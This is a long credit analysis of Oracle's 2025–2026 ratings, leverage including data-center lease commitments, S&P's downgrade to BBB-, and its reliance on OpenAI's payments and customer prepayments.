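In November Fitch also judged that Oracle had enough money for near-term capital spending, counting more than $37 billion of cash and securities plus $20 billion from the new bonds and shares. Oracle went further, telling Moody's and investors that the money would last until the business could fund itself, by fiscal 2029.

If Oracle uses cash at the rate Moody's measured, $35 billion a year, its $57 billion will last about 20 months. If the $37 billion was Oracle's balance at the end of August, the cash would run out in the spring of 2028, just before fiscal 2029 begins. Rising earnings and supplier financing should make it last longer, while higher capital spending will use it up faster. Oracle's claim is therefore plausible, but it leaves little room for delay.

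Oracle will also need the bond market to refinance existing debt. About $10 billion comes due in fiscal 2028, and Fitch expects Oracle to replace it with new borrowing. Fitch finds the rest of the schedule somewhat reassuring because repayments are spread out as far as 2066.

### Fitch's stricter view in 2022

In November 2022, after Oracle had borrowed to buy Cerner, a health-records company, Fitch cut Oracle's rating from BBB+ to BBB. In *Fitch Downgrades Oracle's IDR to 'BBB'; Outlook Negative; Rating Watch Resolved* (2022), Fitch Ratings used the same 3.5x limit and expected leverage to return to it by about May 2024. Fitch made the outlook negative even though this wait of 18 months was shorter than the one it accepted in October 2025.

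Reducing leverage was also easier then. Oracle was generating about $9 billion of cash a year after dividends. It only had to repay $4.75 billion of bonds as they came due and hold share buybacks to about $600 million a quarter, compared with $16.2 billion in all of fiscal 2022. It largely did so, with net buybacks of $2.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $847 million in fiscal 2025. By October 2025, Fitch had a stable outlook on the company again.

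This episode is some evidence that Oracle keeps its promises to the rating agencies when it can. But in 2022 Oracle could reduce its leverage mainly through its own restraint, while now it depends on builders finishing and customers paying. On that comparison, the outlook should be at least as cautious today as it was then.

In 2022, Fitch expected Oracle's revenue to grow by low to mid single digits, so any improvement in leverage would be slow. Oracle now has contracts worth several times its yearly revenue and has sold $35 billion of equity. These give Fitch good reason to expect leverage to fall faster once revenue arrives, but less reason to be confident that the revenue will arrive on time.

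In its 2022 release, Fitch also said it might downgrade Oracle if cash from operations minus capital spending stayed below 15% of debt. For the twelve months to November 2025, the figure was about minus 12%. A temporary dip would not count as failing this test either, but Oracle would now fail it because its dip is due to last several years.

Borrowers pay the agencies that rate them, which may explain why Moody's and Fitch have been patient with Oracle. Fitch discloses that its fees generally run from $1,000 to $750,000 per bond issue. This conflict of interest is a reason to check an agency's reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the agencies disagree. S&P also charges the companies it rates, and it cut Oracle's rating in July.

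### Why the outlooks differ

Moody's and Fitch both think the most likely outcome is that Oracle spends heavily for another year or two and its leverage then falls as customers pay. They differ mostly in how much weight they give to the chance that this goes wrong. In October 2025 Fitch named OpenAI among the customers whose contracts made the risk manageable. Moody's treats reliance on OpenAI as one of the main reasons it might lower the rating.

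An outlook can be stable even when leverage is forecast to exceed the limit, if leverage is likely to fall back below it and will do so soon. Fitch makes a good case that the fall is likely. But a stable outlook has to hold for a year or two, and Oracle's spending plans have changed more than once a year. Moody's negative outlook fits that record better, even if one accepts Fitch's revenue forecast.

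At the end of July, Morgan Stanley's Tyler said that Oracle might have two ratings at the lowest investment grade, "maybe even by calendar year-end". The November affirmations make that unlikely for 2026. If a second agency follows S&P, the outlooks suggest it will probably be Moody's. A one-notch cut would lower Moody's rating to Baa3, equivalent to S&P's.

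## Why Oracle was cut to one step above junk in July 2026

S&P and Moody's both changed their outlooks on Oracle to negative in July 2025. Moody's has so far only warned of a downgrade, but S&P, after affirming its BBB rating in February 2026, lowered it to BBB- on July 9. It also cut the short-term rating and made the outlook stable. In the announcement, quoted by the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch (2026), S&P's analysts wrote that Oracle's AI business "is increasing its overall credit risk". According to PPC Land, S&P also admitted that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments" the business required.

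### What S&P underestimated

In July 2025 S&P put Oracle's leverage at 3.3x and said it could lower the rating if leverage stayed above 3.5x over the next two years with no clear path to improvement. It expected revenue to grow 16% in fiscal 2026, capital spending to reach nearly $27 billion, and free cash flow to be about $1 billion.

Revenue grew 17%, Ranganathan reported, close to S&P's forecast. But capital spending was $55.7 billion, twice the forecast, and free cash flow was nearly minus $24 billion, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. S&P had said in 2025 that Oracle's newest contracts would probably push spending above the forecast and might push leverage above 3.5x.

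S&P loosened its limit during the following year. By July 2026, the downgrade trigger for the BBB rating was 4x, up from 3.5x. That helped Oracle a little, because S&P measured its leverage at 3.6x in May, over the old limit but under the new one. The change didn't save the rating, though, because S&P expected leverage well above 4x in fiscal 2027, both before and after it revised its forecasts:

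| S&P's forecast for fiscal 2027 | Earlier | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $60 billion | $90 to $95 billion |
| Free cash flow | Minus $24 billion | Nearly minus $42 billion |
| Leverage | 4.8x | Mid-4x range |

S&P's earlier figures were about as optimistic as other analysts' forecasts. In February, forecasts cited by IFR put Oracle's spending at $62 billion in fiscal 2027, with a deficit of $21.4 billion. Oracle then said it expected to spend $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P attributed most of the increase to more expensive components and new contracts. The two affect Oracle's credit differently because a new contract brings in revenue as well as costs, while higher component prices bring in no extra revenue unless the customer has agreed to pay the difference.

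The forecast deficit grew by $18 billion, much less than capital spending did, because the forecast allows for the $20 to $25 billion that customers are due to repay. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026), an accounting professor at Purdue University, quoted S&P as saying it was "playing catch up" with forecasts of capital spending. Koharki thinks even BBB- is too high.

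### Why the rating fell when the leverage forecast improved

S&P's new leverage forecast was lower than the old one but still above the 4x limit. S&P's Chang later said the forecast peak of 4.4x would come in fiscal 2027 or 2028. Oracle had had a year under the negative outlook to get on course for leverage below the limit, and it had not done so.

S&P also attributed part of the improvement to the $5 billion of preferred stock and the $20 billion of common shares that Oracle planned to sell. If Oracle's EBITDA in fiscal 2027 is about $40 billion, a little above its pace in the summer, $25 billion of equity lowers leverage by about 0.6x, more than the roughly 0.4x drop in S&P's forecast. Without the equity, the forecast would have risen to roughly 5x. Even if the earlier forecast already counted the preferred stock, the common shares alone would lower leverage by about 0.5x, so the rest of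 the forecast must have worsened slightly.

Leverage also measures Oracle's debt at a single date, but Oracle has to finance a cash deficit every year until cash flow turns positive. S&P expected the deficit to narrow to about $25 billion in fiscal 2028 and cash flow to turn positive by 2029, according to BondbloX, a bond-trading platform. The expected deficits for fiscal 2027 and 2028 add up to $67 billion, and two years of dividends bring the total to about $79 billion. The $20 billion share program covers about a quarter of that.

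The share sales still helped Oracle. They kept the forecast below 4.5x, S&P's limit for BBB-. S&P also took them as a sign of Oracle's commitment to investment grade, and expected the company to sell more shares after 2026 if its credit measures weakened enough to threaten that rating.

If leverage had been the only issue, Oracle would have needed about $16 billion more equity to keep its BBB rating. With EBITDA of $40 billion, that would have lowered its leverage from 4.4x to 4x. Even that might not have been enough, because S&P's view of the business had also worsened.

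### A riskier mix of businesses

Oracle's older business sells databases and other software that companies build their operations around. Customers pay year after year, and Oracle needs little new equipment to serve them. S&P had based the higher rating on this steady revenue. Cloud infrastructure, which requires heavy upfront spending, made up 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expects it to reach almost 60% by fiscal 2028.

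According to Koharki, S&P forecast that Oracle's revenue would rise 239%, from $42.4 billion in fiscal 2022 to about $144 billion in fiscal 2028. Between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028, cloud infrastructure revenue would grow from about $18 billion to around $85 billion, and revenue from everything else, including software, would grow from about $49 billion to almost $60 billion. S&P would have had little reason to downgrade the software business on its own. But Oracle's bondholders lend to the whole company, and most of its revenue would soon come from cloud infrastructure, which is riskier.

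S&P called the path to profit in that part "uncertain". Koharki asked how this could fit with S&P's own forecast of strong growth in revenue and accounting profit through 2028. A reasonable answer is that Oracle leases data centers for 15 to 19 years but signs customers for up to five, a mismatch that Chang called an "absolutely key risk". The first customer contract provides a firm basis for forecasts through 2028. But a data center on a 15-year lease needs about three such contracts in a row, and nobody knows what the second customer will pay.

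Even the first contract takes years to generate cash. On a call about the downgrade on July 13, S&P said that Oracle should be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five" of its contracts. If a customer fails in the second year, Oracle loses the cash flow that was supposed to repay its investment. This risk is more serious because about half of Oracle's contracted revenue comes from OpenAI.

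S&P also called AI infrastructure a "no moat business", meaning that Oracle has no lasting advantage to stop competitors from taking its customers. It pointed out that the rocket company SpaceX has begun leasing computing power to Alphabet and the AI developer Anthropic, and said that Meta might also start competing this way. PPC Land noted that Anthropic's deal was later described as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. If customers can lease large amounts of computing power for such short terms, Oracle will find it harder to persuade them to renew for five years.

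Oracle has some bargaining power today. Its contracted revenue kept growing even after it began asking customers to pay in advance, which S&P counted in its favor. But customers may accept such terms only because computing power is scarce. S&P warned that demand could fall if AI developers could no longer raise outside money or stopped subsidizing their users, or if AI's results disappointed businesses. In S&P's view, none of this affects the industry's economics now, but it could lower the price Oracle gets when customers renew their contracts.

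### The comparison with other large cloud companies

Like Oracle, the other large builders of AI infrastructure face negative cash flow. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), published in August, forecast negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for all six of the largest builders: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. It projected no recovery until 2029, the same year S&P expects Oracle's cash flow to recover.

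S&P judged Oracle more vulnerable to a downturn than Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Google could move spare chips to its search engine or its own AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft also have large businesses that need computing power. Oracle relies much more on outside customers. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reported this contrast, along with S&P's view that the other three have deeper financial reserves. S&P still thought an OpenAI collapse would seriously hurt those three companies' balance sheets.

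The reserves are probably the more important difference. A company that takes over its own empty data center avoids buying capacity elsewhere, but it still loses the rent. It can absorb that loss if it has little debt and a profitable main business, as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft do. Google's free cash flow was about $73 billion last year, according to The Next Web. Alphabet also raised $85 billion for AI by selling shares, but its credit rating was not close to junk when it did.

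In its models for the sector, S&P generally assumes that revenue will accelerate and capital spending will grow more slowly from 2028. If that happens a year late, the other companies can borrow more and still be rated well above junk, but Oracle can't.

### How much room the stable outlook leaves

S&P made the outlook stable because it expected Oracle to show "consistent improvements toward profitability" as data centers opened. But on the July call, it called Oracle and SpaceX outliers among investment-grade companies, said that Oracle's current credit measures were not investment grade, and described the company as a "show me" story with limited visibility. The stable outlook means that S&P doesn't expect to change the rating while it waits for Oracle to show those improvements.

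Oracle has little room for error, since its forecast peak leverage is only 0.1x below S&P's limit of 4.5x. That gap equals roughly $3 billion of debt at the $30 billion of EBITDA that Oracle earned in fiscal 2026, or roughly $4 billion at $40 billion of EBITDA. By comparison, S&P had just raised its forecast of one year's cash deficit by $18 billion. Leverage would also reach 4.5x if debt were unchanged and EBITDA came in a little over 2% below forecast.

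Still, Oracle would not necessarily lose its rating over a brief peak at 4.6x, and it can also widen its safety margin by selling shares. At November's share price of $116, selling about 1% of the company would raise $4 billion and double that margin.

Regaining the BBB rating would be harder than keeping it would have been. S&P would want leverage to stay near the mid-3x range and cash flow to be consistently positive, and it called an upgrade within two years unlikely.

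### Whether the margin survived the November bonds

Press coverage of Oracle's $10 billion bond sale in November included the opinions of Moody's and Fitch but apparently not S&P's. S&P did not change its rating or outlook. The sale's effect on S&P's leverage forecast for Oracle depends on what S&P had already assumed.

By July, S&P could have known that more money was coming, because Oracle's June plan for fiscal 2027 included another $20 billion besides the share program. That money turned out to be half bonds and half shares. With EBITDA of $40 billion, and everything else as S&P forecast, the possibilities are:

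| What S&P had assumed for the other $20 billion | Oracle's debt compared with that assumption | Peak leverage |
|---|---|---|
| All bonds | $10 billion lower | About 4.15x |
| Half bonds, half shares | The same | 4.4x |
| All shares | $10 billion higher | About 4.65x |

The last case is unlikely, because S&P expected Oracle to finance its deficits with a mix of debt and equity. Oracle therefore probably kept its margin, which may have grown to 0.35x. If Oracle had borrowed the whole $20 billion, the margin would have been at most 0.1x.

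Oracle's October limit on new fundraising, which the November sale used up, offers less protection than it appears to. S&P had expected Oracle to keep raising capital for two or three years. If S&P's deficit forecasts are right, and a quarter of the fiscal 2027 outflow had occurred by the end of August, Oracle needs about $67 billion from then until May 2028, including dividends, and has about $57 billion. It could cover the $10 billion shortfall with supplier financing, which EconoTimes listed among its expected sources, but that would do little to strengthen its credit. Leverage will be lower than S&P forecast only if Oracle spends less, earns more or sells more shares.

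S&P could also lower the rating even if Oracle stayed within the leverage limit. It could do so if it took a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry, or if it stopped believing that Oracle was on a path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029. Koharki gives the cash flow deadline as 2028, but PPC Land and BondbloX both give 2029, which also fits S&P's August forecast for the sector. BNN Bloomberg reported that Oracle expects its capital spending to peak this fiscal year and next. Cash flow would then have to turn positive by the first year of lower spending, so even a one-year delay in Oracle's building program could lead to a downgrade.

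## Whether Oracle's leases should count as debt

S&P put Oracle's leverage at 3.6x in May 2026. In November, Rod Dubitsky, who writes a newsletter on credit risk, put it at 9.3x. Most of the gap comes from leases. Oracle has promised hundreds of billions of dollars in rent for data centers that are still under construction, and almost none of that rent appears on its balance sheet yet.

### The critics' case

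Dubitsky thinks Oracle's balance sheet is "constructed to fail" and its rating is about six notches too high. Six notches below S&P's BBB- is B-, well below investment grade. He counts about $300 billion of binding leases and equipment purchases on top of $135 billion of debt. He argues that Oracle has to pay its landlords and suppliers regardless, but may not collect the revenue meant to cover those payments. OpenAI may not have the money, customers' contracts may contain exits that Oracle's leases lack, and the leases run much longer than the contracts.

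Koharki, the accounting professor, makes a narrower argument that barely involves leases. He took S&P's forecasts for fiscal 2022 through 2028 and asked how they fit an investment-grade rating. The forecasts have debt rising 412% and revenue only 239%, with free cash flow 32% lower after three years of deficits. He also noticed that S&P expects interest costs to rise only 271%, which would require Oracle's average interest rate to fall by more than a quarter while its credit was getting worse.

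Leases may partly explain how Oracle's debt could grow faster than its interest even though its new bonds carry higher interest rates than its old ones. Oracle records the interest built into most of its leases as rent. If S&P counted those leases as debt but left out that interest, debt would outgrow interest without any fall in rates. Koharki's main objection would remain. S&P says it is "still giving the company time to prove their business case". Koharki doesn't mind agencies doing that, but he thinks too much has to go right in this case.

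### When a lease becomes a liability

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a liability when a lease begins, not when the lease is signed. A data center lease normally begins when the landlord hands over the space. The liability equals the present value of the rent, so payments due later count for less.

Suppose Oracle signs a 15-year lease in 2026 at $100 million a year and gets the building in 2028. Until then, the $1.5 billion of rent appears only in the notes to its accounts, as part of a total. In 2028, Oracle records a liability of about $990 million, using the 5.7% average discount rate on its current leases. The other $510 million is interest over the 15 years.

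It makes some sense to wait until a building is delivered before counting its lease as debt, because Oracle can't use the building until then and a landlord who never delivers it generally can't collect rent. But Oracle can't simply walk away from a lease because its own customer has changed its mind, so it is committed long before the lease is recorded as a liability.

Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, discloses in one short paragraph of note 9 that Oracle had $260 billion of leases that had not begun at the end of May, nearly all for data centers. They run for 15 to 19 years and start between the summer of 2026 and fiscal 2029. The same note gives a year-by-year payment schedule and a present value for leases that have begun, but neither for the $260 billion. The paragraph also discloses a commitment much closer to ordinary debt than the rent was, Oracle's guarantee of up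 to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026.

Oracle's commitments for leases that have not yet begun rose from $248 billion in November 2025 to $288 billion by August 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). A lease drops out of this total when it begins. Leases worth about $23 billion began in fiscal 2026, but the total still grew because Oracle is signing leases faster than builders are finishing the facilities it has already leased.

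### Rebuilding leverage from the annual report

Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion consists of bonds, loans and other borrowings. It excludes all leases, even those that have begun. Oracle's EBITDA for fiscal 2026, calculated from the annual report, is $29.9 billion. The table starts from these figures and adds the leases.

| What counts as debt, May 2026 | Debt | EBITDA | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
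| Reported borrowings | $129.5 billion | $29.9 billion | 4.3x |
| Plus finance leases that have begun | $137.2 billion | $29.9 billion | 4.6x |
| Plus operating leases that have begun | $167.4 billion | $32.7 billion | 5.1x |
| Plus future leases at present value | $318 billion | $32.7 billion | 9.7x |
| Same, with future leases at full value | $427 billion | $32.7 billion | 13.1x |

Finance leases resemble buying an asset with a loan. Oracle owed $7.7 billion on them. Their cost is recorded as amortization and interest, which EBITDA excludes, so counting these leases as debt doesn't change EBITDA.

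Oracle owed another $30.2 billion on operating leases, which are more like ordinary rentals. The table adds their fiscal 2026 rent of $2.8 billion back to EBITDA, as Fitch does, so that no lease counts as both a debt and a cost.

The resulting 5.1x is a fair measure of what Oracle owed in May, but it slightly overstates the company's leverage. Oracle's lease liabilities rose from $16.4 billion to $37.9 billion during the year. The ratio counts all of the new leases as debt, while EBITDA includes only a few months of revenue from many of the new sites.

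Estimating the present value of the $260 billion takes more guesswork. Spread evenly over 17 years, the middle of Oracle's range, it comes to about $15.3 billion a year. Discounted at 5.7%, that rent is worth about $164 billion on the dates the leases begin. If the average lease begins a year and a half after May 2026, the rent was worth about $151 billion that month, which is the figure in the table. Using the August total of $288 billion would add about 0.5x.

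At a discount rate of 7%, roughly what Oracle paid on its November bonds, the rent would be worth $149 billion on the leases' starting dates instead of $164 billion. A company whose credit is getting worse usually has to borrow at higher rates, so it can report less debt for the same new lease.

### The earnings missing from 9.7x

Oracle's leverage could be 9.7x only if it owed all the rent on its new data centers while earning no revenue from them. The leases start at different times over about three years, and Oracle has signed customers for much of the space, though a single site could open without a customer and owe rent with no revenue.

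Dubitsky seems to have done something similar to get 9.3x. With fiscal 2026 EBITDA of $29.9 billion, that ratio would mean debt of about $278 billion, far more than Oracle's borrowings and current leases combined. Unless he used a much lower earnings figure, most of the difference must come from future commitments. He probably discounted them or counted only some, since adding his full $300 billion of commitments to $135 billion of debt would put leverage above 13x.

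Oracle's annual report lists commitments that add up to almost his $300 billion: the $260 billion of leases, $13.3 billion of other commitments, mainly for data-center power, and $19 billion of cloud equipment purchases agreed to after May. The last two aren't debt yet. Power is a running cost, like wages, and equipment adds to debt only if Oracle borrows to pay for it. A forecast that includes both the purchase contract and the later borrowing counts the same equipment twice.

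Any estimate that includes the future revenue should also include the borrowing that may be needed to earn it. A leased data center earns nothing until Oracle fills it with chips, and Oracle may have to borrow to buy them. The next table assumes that every lease in the $260 billion has begun and shows two levels of borrowing, the $140 billion Oracle had after the November bond sale and $60 billion more than that. Leases add $202 billion in both cases, made up of $38 billion for those that had begun by May and $164 billion for the rest. EBITDA is measured before subtracting about $19 billion of yearly rent.

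| Once all the leases have begun | EBITDA before rent | Leverage with $140 billion borrowed | With $200 billion borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch's 2029 revenue of $180 billion, 55% margin | $118 billion | 2.9x | 3.4x |
| Revenue of $120 billion, 40% margin | $67 billion | 5.1x | 6.0x |

If Fitch is right about revenue and margins, Oracle can comfortably afford the leases. In the bad case, Oracle would have doubled its EBITDA before rent and still be at least as leveraged as it was in May, which would put it above the limits all three agencies have set for investment grade. Counting the leases as debt therefore changes how far Oracle's results can fall short before it exceeds those limits, but it doesn't show that Oracle already has more debt than it can handle.

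These figures also come from a period when the first customers are still paying. Oracle signs customers for up to five years, and rent for the first five years is only about $65 billion of the $164 billion. The other $99 billion, about 60%, falls due after the first contracts end, when Oracle will need renewals or new customers. Dubitsky's strongest point is that the leases outlast the customer contracts, and revenue forecasts for 2028 or 2029 don't show whether Oracle can cover the later rent.

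### How the agencies treat leases

The agencies and the critics agree that a lease is a form of debt once it has begun. They disagree mainly about leases that haven't begun, which the agencies include in their forecasts along with the revenue they expect those leases to generate.

S&P's leverage figure of 3.6x for May can be reproduced from the annual report. Leverage including current leases is 5.1x. Adding $4.8 billion of stock-based pay back to EBITDA lowers it to 4.5x, and subtracting Oracle's $31.9 billion of cash from its debt lowers it to 3.6x. Other combinations of adjustments come close, but these fit S&P's usual method. If S&P used them, its figure includes about $38 billion of leases and is still below the 4.3x that excludes leases.

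Adding stock compensation back to earnings and subtracting cash from debt both make Oracle's debt look smaller relative to its earnings. Oracle would probably have to pay its engineers more in cash if it stopped giving them shares. Subtracting cash is reasonable for a company that could use it to repay debt, but Oracle has already earmarked its cash for construction.

PPC Land reported that S&P added the $260 billion of future leases to Oracle's debt. S&P can't have added it all at once, because the leases and reported borrowings total about $390 billion, and leverage of 4.4x would then require EBITDA of nearly $90 billion.

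S&P probably adds the leases to debt as they begin, and its forecast for fiscal 2027 supports this. Suppose Oracle's EBITDA reaches $40 billion that year, or about $50 billion with rent and stock-based pay added back. At the forecast leverage of 4.4x, debt minus cash would be $220 billion, about $84 billion more than in May. The forecast cash deficit and dividends, minus the $20 billion share program, account for only about $28 billion of the increase. The remaining $56 billion is about a third of the $164 billion of future leases, the share that would begin in one year if they started evenly over three.

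Fitch usually values leases at eight times a year's rent, which gives a lower figure for long leases. This method would value Oracle's future leases at about $122 billion when they begin, rather than $164 billion. It also understates lease obligations when a company is adding leases quickly. Eight times Oracle's operating rent in fiscal 2026 is $22 billion, but the company already owed $30 billion on those leases.

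Moody's and S&P disagree on how to treat some of the newer data-center leasing deals, IFR reported. Moody's view was the one likely to make the big cloud companies hesitate, because such deals could affect their ratings. The deals are unusual enough that the agencies still decide on adjustments case by case. An agency could therefore change its calculation of Oracle's leverage by reconsidering a contract, even if Oracle borrowed nothing.

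The same question applies to Oracle's options for saving cash. CreditSights' *Oracle Client FAQs*, from January 2026, listed leasing chips as one possible way to reduce debt. Leasing would reduce Oracle's reported borrowings, but any measure that includes leases would count the chip leases as debt. Oracle would benefit from having more time to pay, but it would not owe much less.

### Why the published figures differ

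The table compares the published leverage figures for Oracle. Its explanations for S&P and Dubitsky are reconstructions.

| Published by | Leverage | Date | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditSights | 2.8x | November 2025 | Subtracts cash and apparently leaves out leases |
| S&P | 3.6x | May 2026 | Counts current leases, subtracts cash, adds back stock-based pay |
| Chalfin and Pugh | About 4.2x | May 2026, forecast in April | Counts leases, doesn't subtract cash |
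| Reuters | 4.3x | May 2026 | Reported borrowings only |
| Moody's | Approaching 5x | Temporary peak, forecast in February 2026 | Generally counts current leases |
| Dubitsky | 9.3x | November 2026 | Adds future commitments to today's earnings |

If restructuring costs, rent and stock-based pay are all added back to EBITDA, the annual report's figures put leverage at 4.3x with current leases included, almost exactly what Chalfin and Pugh had forecast. Reuters also got 4.3x, leaving out leases but using a stricter measure of earnings. In the same analysis, carried by Euronext, Reuters said that the future leases made the picture more worrying.

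Dubitsky compares his 9.3x with the 3x that he thinks an investment-grade company needs. The two figures aren't comparable, because agencies apply their limits to measures excluding leases that haven't begun. A limit for a measure that included $151 billion of future leases would have to be much higher.

### What remains of the six notches

Dubitsky also objects that Oracle reports customers' advance payments as cash from operations when they work like loans. In the quarter to August, prepayments supplied $11.4 billion of about $23 billion in operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes. Oracle's accounting partly supports him, because Oracle records interest expense on large prepayments it receives well before providing the service. It received $4.6 billion of these in fiscal 2026. Counting that sum and the August quarter's $11.4 billion as debt would add about 0.5x to leverage. But unlike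 bonds, prepayments are normally repaid in computing power, and Oracle would owe cash only if it failed to deliver.

Dubitsky also ridicules S&P for keeping Oracle at investment grade partly because of the company's "commitment" to that rating. He says S&P repeated this position in mid-November. The commitment would be weak evidence on its own, but Oracle has backed it by selling $35 billion of equity.

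His own estimates suggest that the leases aren't the main problem. He calculates that Oracle's AI program would fall about $172 billion short if customers paid 75% of what they have promised, and about $514 billion short if they paid 25%. Each additional 25% of the contracts that customers pay reduces the shortfall by about $171 billion, and if that pattern continues, the shortfall almost disappears when they pay in full. Breaking even would be a poor return on a program this large, but it would not be a default. A B- rating therefore makes sense only if one expects customers to leave a large part of their contracts unpaid, and counting the leases as debt gives no reason to expect that.

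## Whether customers' payments will arrive before Oracle must borrow more

Unlike Dubitsky, Oracle assumes that its customers will pay in full, and soon enough that it won't need another large sale of bonds. Its remaining performance obligations grew from $553 billion at the end of February 2026 to $638 billion in May and $664 billion in August. Oracle expected to recognize about $77 billion of May's total as revenue within a year, $217 billion over the two years after that, and the rest later. OpenAI accounts for nearly half of the total, so the disagreement is largely about OpenAI's payments.

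### How the OpenAI contract turns into cash

*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) puts the value of OpenAI's contract at $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, about twice what Oracle's whole cloud infrastructure business earns at its current pace.

Oracle generally starts recognizing revenue when it makes a service available. It bills cloud customers monthly, quarterly or annually, and payment is usually due 30 days later. If OpenAI's contract follows this pattern, a site brings in no cash until the landlord has finished the building and Oracle has installed the chips and handed over the computing power.

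OpenAI said in July 2025 that it and Oracle planned another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). If the $300 billion pays for that capacity, Oracle would earn about $13 billion a year from each gigawatt, and opening a one-gigawatt site three months late would defer about $3.3 billion of that revenue.

Oracle is building much faster than it was a year ago. In June Magouyrk told analysts that the company would deliver close to a gigawatt over the summer, nearly as much as in the previous four quarters combined, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026). Oracle (2026) reported in September that it had delivered 850 megawatts. At that pace, delivering 4.5 gigawatts would take 16 months even if all the new capacity went to OpenAI.

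Oracle (2025) planned for cloud infrastructure revenue of $18 billion in fiscal 2026, $34 billion in 2027, $77 billion in 2028, $129 billion in 2029 and $166 billion in 2030. It met the first target and is on course for the second, which requires an average of $8.9 billion a quarter over the next three quarters, up from $7.4 billion in the latest. The fiscal 2028 target will be harder to meet because this revenue has to more than double that year.

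### What Oracle owes if OpenAI doesn't pay

Oracle's annual report warns that if a key customer can't pay, the company could be locked into data-center space, equipment and financing without the revenue to match. It adds that it may be unable to find another use for the space on acceptable terms.

Rent on all the leases that had not begun by May averages about $15 billion a year. If half of that is for OpenAI's sites, Oracle would owe landlords $7 billion to $8 billion a year for them. Interest on its debt, including November's bonds, would cost at least $6.4 billion a year. Oracle would also have to pay for any chips it had ordered or bought on credit.

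If OpenAI defaulted, Oracle could probably still pay its rent and interest for some time. In fiscal 2025, before most of the AI contracts, its operations brought in $20.8 billion after interest. Subtracting the rent on OpenAI's sites and the interest added since then leaves about $10 billion. Dividends take $6 billion of that, and the remaining $4 billion or so would cover little of the bonds coming due or the chips already ordered. A default would therefore threaten Oracle's investment-grade rating well before its ability to pay interest.

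### OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI is privately held, so outsiders know its finances mainly from press reports. Early in 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its revenue forecasts but also predicted $111 billion more cash burn through 2030. Because OpenAI pays some of its bills with investors' money, its ability to pay Oracle depends on continued fundraising as well as sales.

The Decoder reported over the summer that OpenAI had postponed its initial public offering to 2027, and that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had to settle for $6 billion instead of $10 billion when it borrowed against its OpenAI shares, because lenders weren't sure what OpenAI was worth. Both reports suggest that raising funds had become harder. Neither means that OpenAI can't pay Oracle, and the loan was SoftBank's, not OpenAI's. But OpenAI now plans to go public at about the time its bills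 from Oracle should start rising steeply.

Oracle's accounts show no sign so far that customers are paying late. In August 2026, customers owed Oracle about 54 days' worth of revenue, the same as a year earlier. Oracle's allowance for unpaid bills fell from $557 million to $542 million in fiscal 2026. But these figures cover all of Oracle's customers, and most of OpenAI's bills are still to come. Customers who pay in advance also lower the 54-day average.

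### How much cash came from customers paying early

Oracle reported record operating cash flow of $23.1 billion for the quarter to August 2026, up 184% from a year earlier. Large customer prepayments made up $11.4 billion of this, or 49%, according to its cash flow statement (Oracle, 2026). Without them, operating cash flow would have been $11.7 billion, up 44%.

| Quarter ending | Operating cash flow | Large prepayments included | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Without the prepayments |
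|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $8.1 billion | None | $8.5 billion | -$0.4 billion | -$0.4 billion |
| November 2025 | $2.1 billion | None | $12.0 billion | -$10.0 billion | -$10.0 billion |
| February 2026 | $7.2 billion | None | $18.6 billion | -$11.5 billion | -$11.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $14.6 billion | $4.6 billion | $16.5 billion | -$1.9 billion | -$6.5 billion |
| August 2026 | $23.1 billion | $11.4 billion | $28.5 billion | -$5.4 billion | -$16.8 billion |

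The first four quarters add up to fiscal 2026's free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion. Without prepayments, the August quarter would have been the worst of the five, although the latest two quarters look better than the winter.

Another $4.0 billion of the August quarter's cash came from other payments for services Oracle had yet to deliver. Some of that is normal, since customers usually pay for a year of software support in advance, and the same category brought in $2.6 billion a year earlier. Including the full $4.0 billion, early payments made up two-thirds of operating cash flow.

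Oracle's cash rose by $7.6 billion during the quarter, mainly because the company sold $20 billion of shares. Without the share sales and the large prepayments, its cash would have fallen by nearly $24 billion, or three-quarters of what Oracle had in May.

Prepayments will probably add less in the rest of the year. Oracle expects customers to contribute $20 to $25 billion toward capital spending in fiscal 2027. If most of that comes as prepayments, Oracle has already received about half, which leaves roughly $3 to $4.5 billion for each remaining quarter. Capital spending should average about $21 billion a quarter.

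### Prepayments, customers' chips and vendor financing

Oracle has three ways to avoid paying for chips upfront with its own or borrowed money. They leave it with different obligations:

| Who pays for the chips at the start | What Oracle owes afterward | If the customer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, with borrowed money | Cash to bondholders | Oracle still owes the full amount |
| The customer, by prepaying | Computing power | Oracle has the cash but loses later payments |
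| The customer, by supplying its own chips | Nothing for the chips | Oracle may have an empty building to rent out |
| The supplier, through vendor financing | Cash to the supplier | Oracle normally still owes the full amount |

Oracle is best protected when customers supply their own chips, because it neither buys the chips nor owes money on them. However, it can then charge only for the building, power and operation, so each site earns less. In March, Oracle had just signed $29 billion of contracts in which customers fund the equipment. Fortune (2026) reported that Magouyrk said that month that customers' hardware and upfront payments let the company "continue expanding without any negative cash flow". That quarter's free cash flow was minus $11.5 billion. His claim makes sense for the new contracts, but Oracle was still paying for equipment under older ones.

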